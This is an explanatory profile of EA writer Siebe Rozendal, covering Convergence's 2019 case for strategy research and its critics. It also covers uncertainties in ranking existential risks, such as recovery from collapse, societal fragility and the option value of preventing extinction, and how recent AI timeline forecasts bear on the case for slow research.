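# Siebe Rozendal on cause prioritization and longtermist AI strategy

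## Who is Siebe Rozendal, and what background do the arguments need?

Siebe Rozendal is a Dutch writer on catastrophic risk and a former organiser in effective altruism (EA), a movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to find and act on the ways of doing the most good. Rozendal's main long pieces on risk, from 2019 and 2020, are about how people who want to protect humanity's long-term future should choose what to work on, and how much they should find out before they act. The later writing is mostly short posts and comments, many about artificial intelligence (AI) and American politics. It appears on the EA Forum, where members of the movement discuss their work, and on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI.

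### From Groningen to EA Netherlands

An older, undated LessWrong biography describes Rozendal as an aspiring existential risk researcher and president of Effective Altruism Groningen, a student group in the northern Netherlands. Rozendal was studying philosophy by 2018. By the summer of 2019 they held an MSc in strategic innovation management and were finishing an MA in philosophy at the University of Groningen, according to *Siebe Rozendal*, a staff page at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER).

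Rozendal also worked for a while as a research assistant at Convergence, an organisation that studies strategies for reducing existential risk. That work led to a long article, *A case for strategy research*, by Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson. According to its acknowledgements, Rozendal wrote the text, Justin Shovelain supplied many of the ideas, and David Kristoffersson did much of the editing. Its arguments are therefore only partly Rozendal's own, even though Rozendal is listed first.

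From July to September 2019, Rozendal was a visiting researcher at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge. CSER describes the project as a high-level model for assessing different human extinction risks, intended to help people prioritize better between them. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports academic work of this kind, sponsored the stay. At some point Rozendal also spent half a year as a research associate working on qualitative aspects of systemic risk, which arises when one failure spreads through connected systems.

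The last post was community director of EA Netherlands, the national organisation. Neither of Rozendal's later biographies gives dates for it. *Updates from the Dutch EA community* (Herbert, LNE and colleagues, 2023) reports that EA Netherlands hired two full-time community builders in February 2022 but does not mention Rozendal, so the start and end of the directorship remain unconfirmed. It also reports that the Dutch movement was still small in 2021, with one university group and one city group, and had thirteen university groups and three city groups a year later. EA Netherlands now counts itself among the larger national EA communities and has paid co-directors in Amsterdam.

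Rozendal left the job because of illness. They write on their EA Forum profile that they have had considerable brain fog while writing everything since 2021, which is a reason to treat the later posts as less worked out than the early ones.

### Why collapse and extinction are so far apart

Rozendal and colleagues repeat a common summary of effective altruism: "figuring out how to do the most good, and then doing it." Most of Rozendal's writing is about the first part. A donor with a million euros could buy malaria nets, pay for campaigns against cages for hens, or fund research on preventing pandemics. Cause prioritization means comparing such problems to decide which should get more money and effort. People who do it usually ask how large a problem is, how much others already do about it, and how much difference extra work would make. Evidence can settle some of this, but not how much a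 hen's suffering counts against a child's life, or how much weight people who do not yet exist should get. Two careful people can choose different causes because they answer those questions differently.

Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. A longtermist can hold that a person alive today matters as much as a person born in a thousand years. The view has practical force because far more people may live in the future than are alive now.

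That is why longtermists care so much about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of another permanent loss of humanity's potential. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow, for example, would be an existential catastrophe even if humanity survived. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves argues that human extinction would plausibly be a huge loss even if other species survived, and even from a standpoint impartial between species, because humans have a much higher capacity for well-being than the other species now on Earth.

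The more familiar reason is the lost future. The notes to a podcast episode, Hear This Idea's *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk*, give a rough estimate by the philosopher Nick Beckstead. He assumes at least a 1% chance that humanity survives for another billion years and, if it does, at least a 1% chance that it goes on to survive for 100 trillion years, presumably by settling space. Multiplying the two chances by 100 trillion years gives humanity an expected future of at least ten billion years.

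Siebe Rozendal uses "global collapse" to mean the loss of critical infrastructure and of more than half the world's population. In a hypothetical collapse, five billion of eight billion people die and the survivors need a thousand years to rebuild. Extinction would kill all eight billion, which is 1.6 times as bad if only the deaths count. If the future counts too, the collapse would lose a thousand years of civilisation and extinction would lose ten billion, on Beckstead's figure, which is ten million times as many. Rozendal points out that moral views don't usually separate the two so sharply. Someone who thinks mainly about people alive today would see both as horrors of roughly the same size.

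Beckstead's percentages are unmeasured assumptions, but the ranking would hold even if they were much lower. If each chance were only a tenth of a percent, the expected future would still be 100 million years, which is 100,000 times the delay.

The ranking depends on the survivors recovering. If they have only a 90% chance of ever rebuilding, the collapse carries a one in ten chance of losing everything. The expected loss then rises from a thousand years to about a billion, and extinction is only about ten times as bad. So the case for treating collapse as less important depends on a probability that few people have studied and that Rozendal lists as an open question. The calculation also leaves out how good those years would be.

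### The PhD in risk analysis

Calculations like these are easy to get wrong, even though they are easy to write down. Rozendal once hoped to do a doctorate in the discipline that specialises in doing them properly, and wrote about it in a quick take (a short, informal post on the EA Forum) a year and a half after applying.

Risk analysts estimate how likely harmful events are and how much harm they would do. Rozendal defines a hazard as an event that could cause harm, and its risk as its probability multiplied by its negative consequences. Both inputs are hard to estimate. A standard tool is the fault tree, which starts from a failure and works backwards through the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it.

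If a plant has two cooling pumps, each with a 1% chance of failing in a given year, multiplying gives a 1 in 10,000 chance that both fail in the same year, but only if the failures are independent. A 0.5% chance each year of a flood that would disable both pumps makes the true figure about fifty times higher. A beginner could not tell this from the first calculation.

Rozendal complains that EA researchers rely heavily on numbers but know few ways to produce them. They use simple Excel sheets, or models in Guesstimate, an online spreadsheet that accepts ranges in place of single figures and simulates the result. Rozendal had the impression that most people in the movement, including Rozendal's own past self, do not understand these methods well enough to judge when they are useful. Training in risk analysis would widen the range of methods and teach the proper use of priors (the probabilities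 an analyst starts from before seeing the evidence), the assumptions hidden in different models, and common mistakes in using them.

The quick take gives no examples of EA estimates that went wrong because people lacked such training, so the claim deserves about as much weight as an insider's impression. It is believable, because the pump mistake is easy to make in any spreadsheet that multiplies a row of probabilities.

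Rozendal recognizes that better methods would not make every question a numerical one. In another quick take, they use the term "paradigm error" for approaching a problem through an unhelpful framework. Their example is trying to estimate the cost-effectiveness of a longtermist project under deep uncertainty, when nobody can defend the probabilities used. The two posts are fairly compatible, since someone who knows what a model assumes can better judge when not to use it.

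The field turned out to be small, and most of its researchers study risks of limited scope that are easier to quantify than the ones that worry longtermists. Rozendal looked into the Society for Risk Analysis, the professional body that runs the field's main journal, and found most of its topics not so interesting, but the overview and some of the contacts useful. One of those contacts was Paul Slovic, a well-known psychologist who now studies the psychology behind mass atrocities. Among EA-aligned organisations, only the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute had an established presence there.

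The two graduate programmes that looked most promising were Engineering and Public Policy at Carnegie Mellon and policy analysis at the Pardee RAND Graduate School. Rozendal investigated only the Pardee RAND programme in depth.

Rozendal wanted to work directly on global catastrophic or existential risk, which substantially narrowed the options. The best preparation is engineering, followed by mathematics, and Rozendal had a background in neither, which ruled out many more. They concede that learning one method very well on any subject would have been useful, but they lacked the motivation to research something not directly relevant. They found no suitable place, and had also come to doubt that pure research was the best fit for them. They still recommend the path to others, especially engineers.

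Rozendal notes an underlying structural problem in passing. Academics can build a career on one specific risk more easily than on existential risk in general, so questions that cut across all the risks tend to be no one's responsibility. This has since improved a little. The University of Cambridge now offers a PhD in Global Risk and Resilience, in which students agree a topic with CSER and are supervised by a member of its staff. The programme would have let Rozendal work on the subject directly, but it consists of individual research and would not by itself provide the quantitative training that first drew Rozendal to risk analysis.

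### The written record

Rozendal's long posts are few and differ in kind. The strategy research article argues for a conclusion and ends with recommendations to researchers and donors. Its sequel, *Four components of strategy research* (MichaelA, Shovelain and colleagues, 2020), appeared on 30 January 2020 and develops the same framework. Rozendal is the last of its four named writers. *Eight high-level uncertainties about global catastrophic and existential risk* (Rozendal, 2019) is the piece most clearly Rozendal's own. It is a list, intended only as a quick overview of what the field did not yet know. Rozendal put the items in no particular order and said they had picked what was at the front of their mind, which was not necessarily what mattered most. Many of the views in the list took shape during the summer at CSER. The EA Forum awarded it a prize, partly because academics new to the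 field could turn the uncertainties into research questions.

After that, the record consists of small pieces. By January 2026 the EA Forum profile showed 460 comments and 3,064 karma, the site's running score of other users' votes. Karma measures how readers received the posts and comments, not whether they were right. The pieces include a proposal to tax suffering directly, a note on antibodies as a neglected defence against pandemics, a warning about how a legal doctrine on federal agencies might affect a future AI regulator, and a complaint that people call short AI timelines "optimistic".

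Rozendal usually indicates how much thought went into a post. One comment on how developers train AI opens with "Shallow take". In another post, Rozendal gave a 10–25% probability that Russia would use a weapon of mass destruction before 2024, noting that the estimate came from a few hours of thinking with little background knowledge. No such attack happened, but that was the likely outcome at those odds, so it is only weak evidence that the forecast was good. In November 2022, Rozendal updated an earlier post to admit that its forecast about new cases of a disease had been wrong.

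Many of the short posts drew objections, some of them good. Rozendal warns in their profile about being bad at keeping up discussions, so a missing reply does not mean Rozendal accepted the objection.

Rozendal's self-descriptions have changed along with their writing. In their Groningen years, they described themselves as an aspiring existential risk researcher. They now write on the EA Forum that they are "most worried about AI and US democracy" and are also interested in reforming biomedical research and development. On LessWrong, under the name Siebe, they say they worry about American democracy and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work.

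## What is strategy research, and does the case for doing more of it hold?

People who want to prevent human extinction have to decide whether to start with pandemics, nuclear weapons or AI, and whether to lobby governments, fund laboratories or keep studying the problem. Strategy research is the work of making such choices well. In June 2019, Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson defined it as "high-level research on how to best achieve a high-level goal" and argued that the field of existential risk needed more of it. They had a stake in that conclusion, since they were writing for Convergence, partly to explain why it existed, and encouraged donors to fund strategy organisations. But they made the argument openly enough for readers to test it.

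### From values to action

The framework has three levels of research, followed by action. Values researchers try to work out what matters, which is roughly ethics. Someone with longtermist values might settle on minimizing existential risk as the overall goal. Strategy researchers look for the best plan for achieving that goal, which will contain smaller goals, such as reducing the competition to build human-level AI. Tactics researchers study how to carry out part of one of these smaller goals, for instance how to build trust and cooperation on AI between the US and Chinese governments. Then somebody has to implement the answer, perhaps by arranging talks between officials.

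Rozendal and colleagues admit that the line between strategy and tactics is blurry. They worry about people who skip strategy altogether and so act on unexamined assumptions. A common one is that when something seems important, you should try to persuade influential people of it. In a new field such assumptions are often wrong, because few people have thought about them and nobody has had feedback.

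Two other kinds of research support all three levels. Informing research is about what the world is like, and improvement research is about developing better methods and concepts for the other kinds of research. For example, a report of a better technique for synthesizing genes is informing research, but a reader with no strategy would not know what to do differently because of it.

Cause prioritization spans more than one level of research. Comparing causes, such as animal welfare and existential risk, overlaps a lot with values research, while choosing between projects within one cause is mostly strategy research. Rozendal and colleagues would count the charity evaluator GiveWell's choice of priority programmes as strategy research, and its evaluations of individual charities as tactics research or input to it.

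### The argument from not knowing

Rozendal and colleagues list what people in a field would know if they had strategic clarity:

- who the relevant actors are
- what actions are available
- how the future might develop from those actions
- which sequences of actions make good plans
- how to prioritize between plans
- that they have not missed any important consideration

They judged that the existential risk field had only a basic understanding of each. That judgment is hard to dispute, but the standard behind it is very high. The last item may be impossible for anyone to know. A LessWrong reader asked which fields did have strategic clarity, and the article contains no example of one.

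For support, they cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and Carrick Flynn's *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (2017). Flynn, who then managed the AI strategy programme at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), thought that tangled, poorly defined questions were holding up most concrete policy work on AI. His post is now headed "No longer endorsed", with no reason given at the top. It still shows what an insider thought at the time, but it is now weaker support for their case.

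The next step in the argument is that useful information can be gained. Earlier researchers changed the field's priorities by finding crucial considerations, ideas that radically change how valuable it is to pursue some major sub-goal, such as the realizations that AI and synthetic biology might be existential risks. Rozendal and colleagues thought there could be more, and named open questions whose answers would shift priorities, including when AI might take off and how likely civilisation is to recover from a collapse. The answer to the recovery question alone can make a millionfold difference to how much worse extinction is than collapse, as the earlier calculation showed.

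Finally, acting without strategic clarity can do lasting harm. A campaigner who approaches the wrong policymakers, or approaches the right ones badly, might make a government less willing for years to take existential risk seriously. Research seems safer to Rozendal and colleagues because its recommendations are general and far from being carried out, which leaves time to catch mistakes.

I think this last step is the weakest. A general mistake can do more damage than a specific one if many projects are built on it. Waiting also has drawbacks. A reader of Flynn's post pointed out that if AI strategists decline to recommend policies, other people will recommend theirs and gain the influence. Rozendal and colleagues partly anticipated this. They warned that exaggerating the uncertainty could hold careful people back while careless ones took the lead, and they accepted that someone may have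 to do "damage control" when others are about to act irreversibly.

### The S-curve model

Strategy may not be the best thing to study even if we know little about it, so Rozendal and colleagues add a model of when each level of research is worthwhile. They assume that the total value produced at a level follows an S-curve, rising slowly, then fast, then slowly again.

Progress is slow at first because the level above is still unsettled, and nobody can plan well for a goal they may abandon. The questions are also vague and tangled together. Progress speeds up once researchers can tell which questions matter and each good answer suggests several new ones. It slows again when the big questions are either solved or look intractable. By then the level below has usually matured enough that extra effort is more useful there. Their rule of thumb is to "do research at the highest level that is most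 sensitive to new ...", and in 2019 they thought that level was strategy.

An S-shaped logistic curve shows this. Suppose the total value is 100 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x is the effort so far, measured from the midpoint. At the midpoint, extra effort adds value at a rate of 25 per unit. Three units away in either direction, the rate is only about 4.5. These numbers are illustrative, and Rozendal and colleagues give none of their own.

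Researchers in a young field at about 5 and an old one at about 95 would see the same slow progress today, because the slope is 4.5 at both points. Three more units of effort would take the young field to about 50, but the old one only to just under 100. The article offers no way to measure where a field stands on the curve, so someone who thinks strategy research is just getting started and someone who thinks it is nearly finished can both accept the model and draw opposite conclusions from it.

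The rule applies only to extra effort. Rozendal and colleagues still wanted some moral philosophers to keep doing moral philosophy, and some money to go to tactics and implementation, partly because trying things out can answer strategic questions.

### Has desk research run out?

A reader called Max made the most thorough criticism in a comment on the EA Forum version of Rozendal and colleagues' article. Max agreed that strategic uncertainty was substantial but doubted that more strategy research would reduce it much. Max argued that the levels of research should constantly inform each other, and that strategy research done without tactics or data had already found most of what it could about existential risk. If the returns were still high, Max would have expected FHI and others to have produced more specific results in the previous five years.

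Max preferred what they called easy wins in informing research, such as better data on AI inputs and outputs, a list of AI milestones for forecasters, or interviews with US officials about how they understand AI. Max was especially pessimistic about outsiders at their desks considering how to divide resources between existential risks. Rozendal replied that this was almost exactly their next project, at CSER, and that they hoped it would change Max's mind.

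Rozendal also conceded that the one-way picture was a simplification and said the levels were meant to be iterative. They agreed that working in government or interviewing officials carries little risk, and that the article should have warned against trying to change things, not against interacting with them. Kristoffersson agreed that strategy research with no data would not be useful, but still thought a modest amount of data could support a lot of valuable work.

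The remaining disagreement was about the future, and Max proposed a way to test it. Convergence could prove Max wrong by producing valuable strategy research "within the next few years". The reply was that Convergence hoped to do so, though foundational research might need time.

### Should the work be public?

Rozendal and colleagues wanted researchers to publish their rough strategic ideas unless doing so created an information hazard, a danger from discovering or spreading true information. Wei Dai, who had long written about AI risk on LessWrong, commented there that he had heard a fair amount of AI strategy discussion already took place in private documents at places such as FHI and OpenAI. If so, strategy research seemed scarcer to outsiders than it was. Wei Dai guessed that it would be best to have a public discussion alongside the private one, because different settings produce different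 biases and therefore different blind spots.

One of the three authors, probably Rozendal, agreed. They thought a few researchers with an engaged audience could sustain a public field, and that people could share dangerous material privately. They added that they still understood information hazards poorly and might change their mind drastically.

Another commenter thought public strategy work probably did more harm than good, because good work would run into information hazards and bad work would confuse people. The reply gave two counterexamples, Eric Drexler's work on AI as a collection of services and the paper on the unilateralist's curse. (The curse is that when any one of several people can act alone, the most optimistic is likely to act, even if the others are right to hold back.) The commenter answered that neither came out of a public research process, and that a private process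 can still produce results worth publishing.

This narrows the dispute considerably. Both sides accept that some finished strategy research should be public, but they disagree about how much unfinished thinking should be. Another critic worried about drawing attention to dangerous ideas, and so declined to give details in public. Outsiders can't easily weigh this objection, and it doesn't show that most strategy research is dangerous.

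### The case for knowing something specific

Some people in policy work give nearly the opposite advice to Rozendal and colleagues. They tell newcomers to become experts in something narrow and boring, such as liability law, export controls or the way the US Congress allocates money. An official can act on a proposal to change one requirement at one agency, but can do little with a call for better disease monitoring. Narrow work also gets quick feedback, whereas people doing broad strategy can go months without noticing that they are making no progress.

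Defenders of abstract work reply that this objection applies mainly to abstract work done badly. Researchers in an established discipline get criticism from colleagues, and some fairly abstract economics has ended up in policy, such as the European Union's system for trading emission permits.

Rozendal and colleagues quote a milder version of the rival advice from Allan Dafoe, then director of the Centre for the Governance of AI. He recommended getting a sense of the research landscape rather than searching for the single most valuable problem. Working on a narrow subject looks safer for most individuals, since they find out sooner whether they are good at it. That doesn't settle how a field should divide its effort, because somebody still has to decide which narrow subjects matter.

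### What Convergence did next

The sequel by MichaelA and colleagues, from January 2020, was an attempt to say what strategy researchers actually do. They divided the work into four components:

1. Mapping the space: finding the possible interventions and the consequences worth considering.
2. Constructing strategies: combining interventions and putting them in order.
3. Modelling causality: working out what each combination would lead to.
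4. Prioritizing between strategies: comparing their expected value.

Their example for the second component is biosecurity. Funding PhDs, recruiting senior researchers and introducing experts to policymakers may achieve more together than separately, and the order matters, so evaluating each one alone would be a mistake.

A reader asked what was new about this. Michael Aird, who posted it, replied that good frameworks often seem intuitive, and that economists gained a lot from writing down obvious facts about supply and demand. That is fair, but economists then derived results that weren't obvious, and the post doesn't get that far. More interestingly, Aird added that mapping may be harder than it looks, because people who have mapped part of a space easily overestimate how much they have covered.

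Published work after the 2019 article is sparse at first and much fuller later. Kristoffersson's own LessWrong list goes straight from posts about information hazards and the downside risks of altruistic projects to Convergence's relaunch in March 2024, with a team of ten. Colleagues may have published in between, but the list doesn't show the steady output promised in the 2019 article.

The new team published 20 articles in 2024 on a budget of $950,000, according to Convergence Analysis' *Convergence 2024 Impact Review*. Some are strategy research in the 2019 sense. One sets out three "theories of victory" for AI governance: an international moratorium, oversight by a single powerful AI authority, and faster development of defensive technology. Another, which Bullock lists among his posts, compares cooperative development, a race for strategic advantage and a global moratorium, and finds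 that the preferred strategy depends on AI timelines and how hard AI is to align.

*The Manhattan Trap*, from January 2025, returns to the US–China example. It argues that the assumptions that might lead the United States to race for superintelligence also make the race extremely dangerous. The most important of these is that the first country to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage. A government that believed its rival was about to gain such an advantage would have a strong reason to stop it, by force if necessary. The paper concludes that cooperation is preferable and achievable.

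The clearest influence on policy came from more specific work. Convergence reports that its proposal for national registries of AI models informed a rule proposed by the US Bureau of Industry and Security, and that some of its language was used in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The team got the idea while surveying existing regulation, when it found that few people had studied registries. In the 2019 terminology, informing research led to tactics research, which is close to what Max had recommended.

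Most of this evidence is Convergence's own account, written while it was raising money. There is some outside confirmation that others have used its work. CFG, a European think tank, drew on Convergence's scenario research and took part in its network of scenario researchers while writing its own AI scenarios.

So Max was mostly right about the timing. The results that would count against the challenge came about five years later, not within a few, and the best of them depended on contact with governments. The stronger claim, that desk research had almost nothing left to find, looks less well supported, because the comparison of global strategies is useful desk research. The record of one small organisation can't settle the question for the whole field.

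The original problem also remains. Convergence Analysis' *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, from 2024, describes AI governance as still lacking strategic clarity. A 2026 funding proposal, *AI Readiness Objectives for AGI Preparedness*, opens with democracies' need for strategic clarity and requests $250,000 to finish a guide for governments. The subject may keep changing faster than anyone can study it, but the continuing lack of clarity still casts some doubt on the hope that research would steadily reduce it.

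### Is there still time?

Rozendal and colleagues acknowledged that their case depends on strategy research having enough time to produce useful results. The more likely human-level AI is to arrive soon, the stronger the case for acting on the current best guess. In 2019 they were too uncertain about AI timelines to act as if those timelines were short, and they thought slower strategies probably had high expected value even after allowing for the chance that time would run out.

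That allowance now has to be much larger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, all forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. By this they mean that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than employ the world's best without any AI. They rely heavily on an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. METR would not be surprised by a speedup anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and the forecasters warn that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors.

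The group's views have changed a lot within a year. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their earlier scenario. That slower pace pointed to a takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029, or somewhat later. As recently as August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported timelines only slightly shorter than before. Forecasts that have changed this much in three months can also change back. Convergence Analysis' *Pathways to short TAI timelines*, from February 2025, argues more modestly that transformative AI by 2035 is plausible, and it could well take longer.

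Suppose a strategy project needs five years to affect policy, about as long as Convergence took. If there is an 80% chance that AI makes the project irrelevant first, it has to be five times as valuable as a project that pays off now. Someone with longer timelines might put that chance at 30%, and then the project has to be only about 1.4 times as valuable. These percentages are only illustrations, but a difference like this can lead people who agree about everything else to disagree about funding the same project.

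For AI, then, anyone who takes the November forecast seriously should be reluctant to start research that will take years to become useful. Convergence had similarly warned in March 2025 that ordinary academic research, advocacy and think tank work might stop being effective if AGI was less than five years away.

The forecast leaves more room for quick strategy work. The AI Futures Project itself published a long-range plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026 and proposals for pacing American AI development in August. A commenter on *AI 2040* thought the plan inadequate but argued that the political will to slow AI down might appear suddenly, and that a good plan has to be ready when it does. A slowdown would also give researchers more time than the forecast allows. Stein-Perlman (2023), in *Framing AI strategy*, gives two reasons to concentrate on near-term scenarios even if they are not the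 most likely: fewer people are preparing for them, and later researchers can deal with later decades.

The case for longer projects is stronger for nuclear war, natural pandemics and recovery from collapse, where short AI timelines do not directly reduce the time available. But AI could still change these risks, and it might soon do much of the desk research more cheaply. This uncertainty matters least for Max's easy wins. A set of interviews with officials, for example, takes months and would be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2027 or 2047.

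## How does Rozendal compare catastrophic risks and choose between causes?

Rozendal called the CSER project that Max had doubted "comprehensive existential risk assessment". In November 2019, Rozendal published a list of eight uncertainties that could overturn a ranking of the risks, though the list doesn't include such a ranking.

Rozendal describes the usual model as treating each hazard separately. An analyst estimates how likely a nuclear war is, then how likely it would be to cause collapse or extinction, and multiplies the two. The analyst does the same for pandemics, AI and extreme climate change, then compares the results. Most of the eight uncertainties concern something this model leaves out.

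### Which catastrophe comes first?

Estimates of existential risk often cover a century and assume that nothing else goes wrong in the meantime. Rozendal proposes discounting each risk by the chance that another catastrophe happens first. Rozendal had often heard people outside EA argue that nobody should worry about AI while climate change threatened disaster sooner.

The arithmetic gives that argument little support. Suppose, for illustration, that AI has a 20% chance of causing extinction after 2050. A 10% chance of a climate catastrophe before then would reduce the AI risk only to 18% (90% of 20%). Even that reduction is probably too large, since a climate catastrophe that humanity survived might only delay AI.

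The discount grows with the earlier risk. One commenter imagined a 90% chance of a biological catastrophe before 2030 and, if humanity escaped it, a 90% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050. The total risk is 99%, of which biology contributes 90 percentage points and AI only 9. The commenter concluded that earlier risks "overshadow" later ones.

Removing either the biological or the AI danger would raise humanity's chance of survival from 1% to 10%, so those figures don't justify putting ten times the effort into biology. The earlier risk in the first example also needs a discount, because people saved from it may still die in the later one. The order of the risks matters mainly to someone who also values the lives lived between them.

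Rozendal adds that civilisation might also reach lasting safety. Anyone nearly certain that superintelligence will come before 2100 should heavily discount the risks after 2100, presumably because superintelligence will by then have either made civilisation safe or ended it.

### Would the survivors rebuild?

The case for prioritizing AI and engineered pandemics over other hazards relies on the belief that humanity would probably recover from anything short of extinction. Rozendal's impression is that people believe this mainly because survivors would have so much time to recover. Earth should stay habitable for another 100 million to a billion years, and natural hazards are unlikely to cause human extinction soon.

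"Probably" is too vague for this purpose. In another illustrative example, a 1% chance of collapse adds 0.1 percentage points to existential risk if recovery is 90% likely, but 0.01 points if recovery is 99% likely. Most people would call both chances of recovery very high, yet preventing the collapse is worth ten times as much in the first case.

Having plenty of time doesn't settle which figure is closer. Rozendal found little research on how long humanity would last after a collapse, how much of that period would have a climate suitable for farming, or whether survivors could industrialise again without the most easily extracted resources. Luke Kemp, who researches collapse, gave him the rule of thumb that a later collapse means worse prospects, but nobody knows how much worse.

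The chance of recovery also depends on the kind of collapse. A pandemic would leave buildings and machines standing, while a nuclear war would destroy many of them. If survivors had a 99% chance of recovering from the pandemic and an 80% chance of recovering from the war, the average would be wrong for both. Rozendal therefore rejects a single probability of recovery, and considers confidence on the question unjustified.

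Later work by Convergence Analysis mostly divides the question into smaller ones. Its collection of crucial questions for longtermists, which Rozendal commented on in draft, distinguishes five outcomes of a collapse: extinction, permanent stagnation, repeated collapse, full recovery, and a "scarred" recovery in which the economy and technology return but the long-term outlook stays worse. It also has separate questions about how many people are needed for genetic diversity and for a specialised economy. A reader with a background in population biology thought genetics was probably not the most important factor. They gave the example of 10,000 survivors scattered in about a hundred groups of a hundred, who would be at particular risk of dying out while the population remained small.

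Rozendal's third uncertainty is the quality of recovery, which is close to the idea of a scarred recovery. As they understood it, the standard approach was to assume that a rebuilt civilisation would have prospects about as good as ours. Rozendal thought a diligent researcher could do better. A society that relied less on fossil fuels might have less trouble with its climate, but it might also reinvent weapons of mass destruction, and the years just after such an invention seem much riskier than the present. Quality could easily matter more than the chance of recovery. For example, if civilisation had a 99% chance of recovering but its future would then be a tenth less valuable, the expected loss would be about 11% of the future's value, almost all of it from lower quality.

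### How fragile is society?

Under the hazard-by-hazard model, only extreme events can bring civilisation down. Rozendal objects that nobody knows how resilient society is. Complex systems can look stable and then fail suddenly, as the financial system did in 2008.

In a hypothetical example, a major hazard has a 5% chance of happening this century and a 50% chance of causing collapse if it does, which adds 2.5 percentage points to the risk of collapse. In a fragile society, twenty smaller shocks might each have a 1% chance of causing collapse, for a combined risk of about 18%. An analyst who listed only the major hazard would miss most of the danger, and a donor who relied on that list would neglect food reserves, backup power and other ways to stop failures from spreading. In a resilient society, the smaller shocks would add little risk, so a list with only the major hazard would be nearly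 right.

A commenter contributed a preprint about a "Fragile World Hypothesis", which holds that a certain kind of complexity is itself a source of risk. The preprint contrasts this with Bostrom's Vulnerable World Hypothesis, in which the danger comes from inventions that would devastate civilisation by default. Cremer and Kemp (2024) go further, calling the threat-based models common in the field simplistic and arguing that they take the field away from best practice in disaster risk reduction and climate science. This criticism is a good reason to study fragility, but a donor can't learn from it how fragile society is, and a fragile society that has been lucky so far may look just like a resilient one.

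Resilience would make the major hazards more likely to end in disruption than in collapse, but they would still do harm. This leads to the fifth uncertainty. A nuclear war that did not cause collapse would still change who held power, and for decades people would think another catastrophe much more likely. Rozendal compares this to the Second World War, which plausibly contributed to the empowerment of women.

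Suppose 2% of nuclear wars would destroy humanity's future and the other 98% would leave it 4% less valuable on average. The less severe wars would then account for nearly two thirds of the expected loss. Nobody has a good estimate of the true figure for that 4%, and the effect could even be positive, since survivors might take the catastrophe as a warning and become more careful.

### What if the future is bad?

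Extinction is far worse than other disasters only if the future it prevents would be good. Rozendal points out that many people doubt it would be, and that the arguments for optimism are speculative. Rozendal wanted someone to write an accessible piece for these doubters, showing either that the future is likely to be valuable or that reducing extinction risk makes sense anyway.

*Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, an extract from a philosophy MA thesis that appears to be Rozendal's, argues that preventing extinction has little "option value", the benefit of keeping a choice open. Bostrom and the philosopher William MacAskill have both appealed to this benefit. The popular argument is that if humanity survives, our wiser descendants can judge whether the future is worth having and change course if it isn't.

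The thesis divides possible future civilisations by whether they can change course and whether they would want to if the outlook were bad. The option to change course is useful only to a civilisation that is both able and willing. But a civilisation that wise, powerful and well coordinated would probably have a good future anyway. The worrying futures are those in which people are powerful but unwise or unable to cooperate, and those people would not use the option.

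For example, if a wise future is worth +100, an unwise one is worth −60, and the two are equally likely, the expected value is +20. It would rise to +50 if the unwise civilisation chose to end itself, but the civilisation carries on because it is unwise.

Rozendal allows for exceptions, such as a small group of altruists who could end a terrible future but not improve it. He notes that a small group of ambitious people could equally end a wonderful one. The argument seems right about the extremes. It is less convincing about a civilisation that starts out foolish and gradually learns, which is presumably what many defenders of option value have in mind. The argument doesn't imply that preventing extinction is a mistake, because the future in the example is still worth +20. But people who want to prevent extinction have to defend their estimate of the future's value themselves.

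A reader of the 2019 list thought s-risks, or risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, should weigh heavily in that estimate. The reader added that preserving intelligent life might be right even if the future looked bad, because suffering could evolve again with nobody there to prevent it. Rozendal agreed that s-risks were important and said that mentioning them only under the seventh uncertainty did not imply otherwise. One answer to the reader's second point, suggested by the thesis, is that intelligent beings would prevent suffering only if they wanted to.

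The seventh uncertainty is how to reach "civilizational invulnerability", a condition in which no catastrophe threatens the future. Rozendal expected the routes to combine technology with changes in law, culture and the economy, but was not sure that research would turn up anything valuable. One promising question, which Aaron Gertler suggested, is how much making the future safer would lower its quality. Surveillance, for example, might stop someone from building a weapon that could destroy civilisation, but it might also help a tyranny last.

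### When the whole approach is wrong

The eighth uncertainty is about the limits of any single model. Rozendal recommends looking at the same risks from several angles, for instance by grouping them by who might cause them, on purpose or by accident. A commenter suggested studying where catastrophes start and how they spread. Rozendal replied that people already knew a little about this. Nuclear winter would probably affect the northern hemisphere more, because nearly all the targets are there, and a new case of a dangerous disease is much more threatening in a country the disease hasn't reached than in one that already has it.

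Rozendal's idea of a paradigm error extends this worry. They distinguish it from two more ordinary mistakes, parameter errors and model errors. The question of whether civilisation would recover can illustrate all three. An analyst who puts the probability of recovery at 99% when it is really 90% makes a parameter error. One who leaves out the quality of the recovered civilisation makes a model error. If nobody can defend any probability of recovery, even trying to calculate one may be a paradigm error.

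Rozendal argues that people rarely notice their own paradigm errors because they judge solutions by the standards of the paradigm they already use. Outsiders notice these errors more easily but use different language, which makes discussion harder. Cremer and Kemp make a related criticism when they object to expected-value reasoning about uncertain existential risks.

Rozendal gives no test for telling a paradigm error from an estimate that is merely difficult, so the label is easy to overuse. Declining to estimate also doesn't remove the need to decide, since a donor who won't put a number on recovery must still choose whether to fund food reserves.

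### Animals not yet born

In a quick take, *Here's an argument I made in 2018 during my philosophy studies*, Rozendal argues that animal advocates, like longtermists, work for future beings. A chicken raised for meat typically lives only a few weeks, while a campaign for better conditions can take years, so most of the birds it helps have not hatched when it begins.

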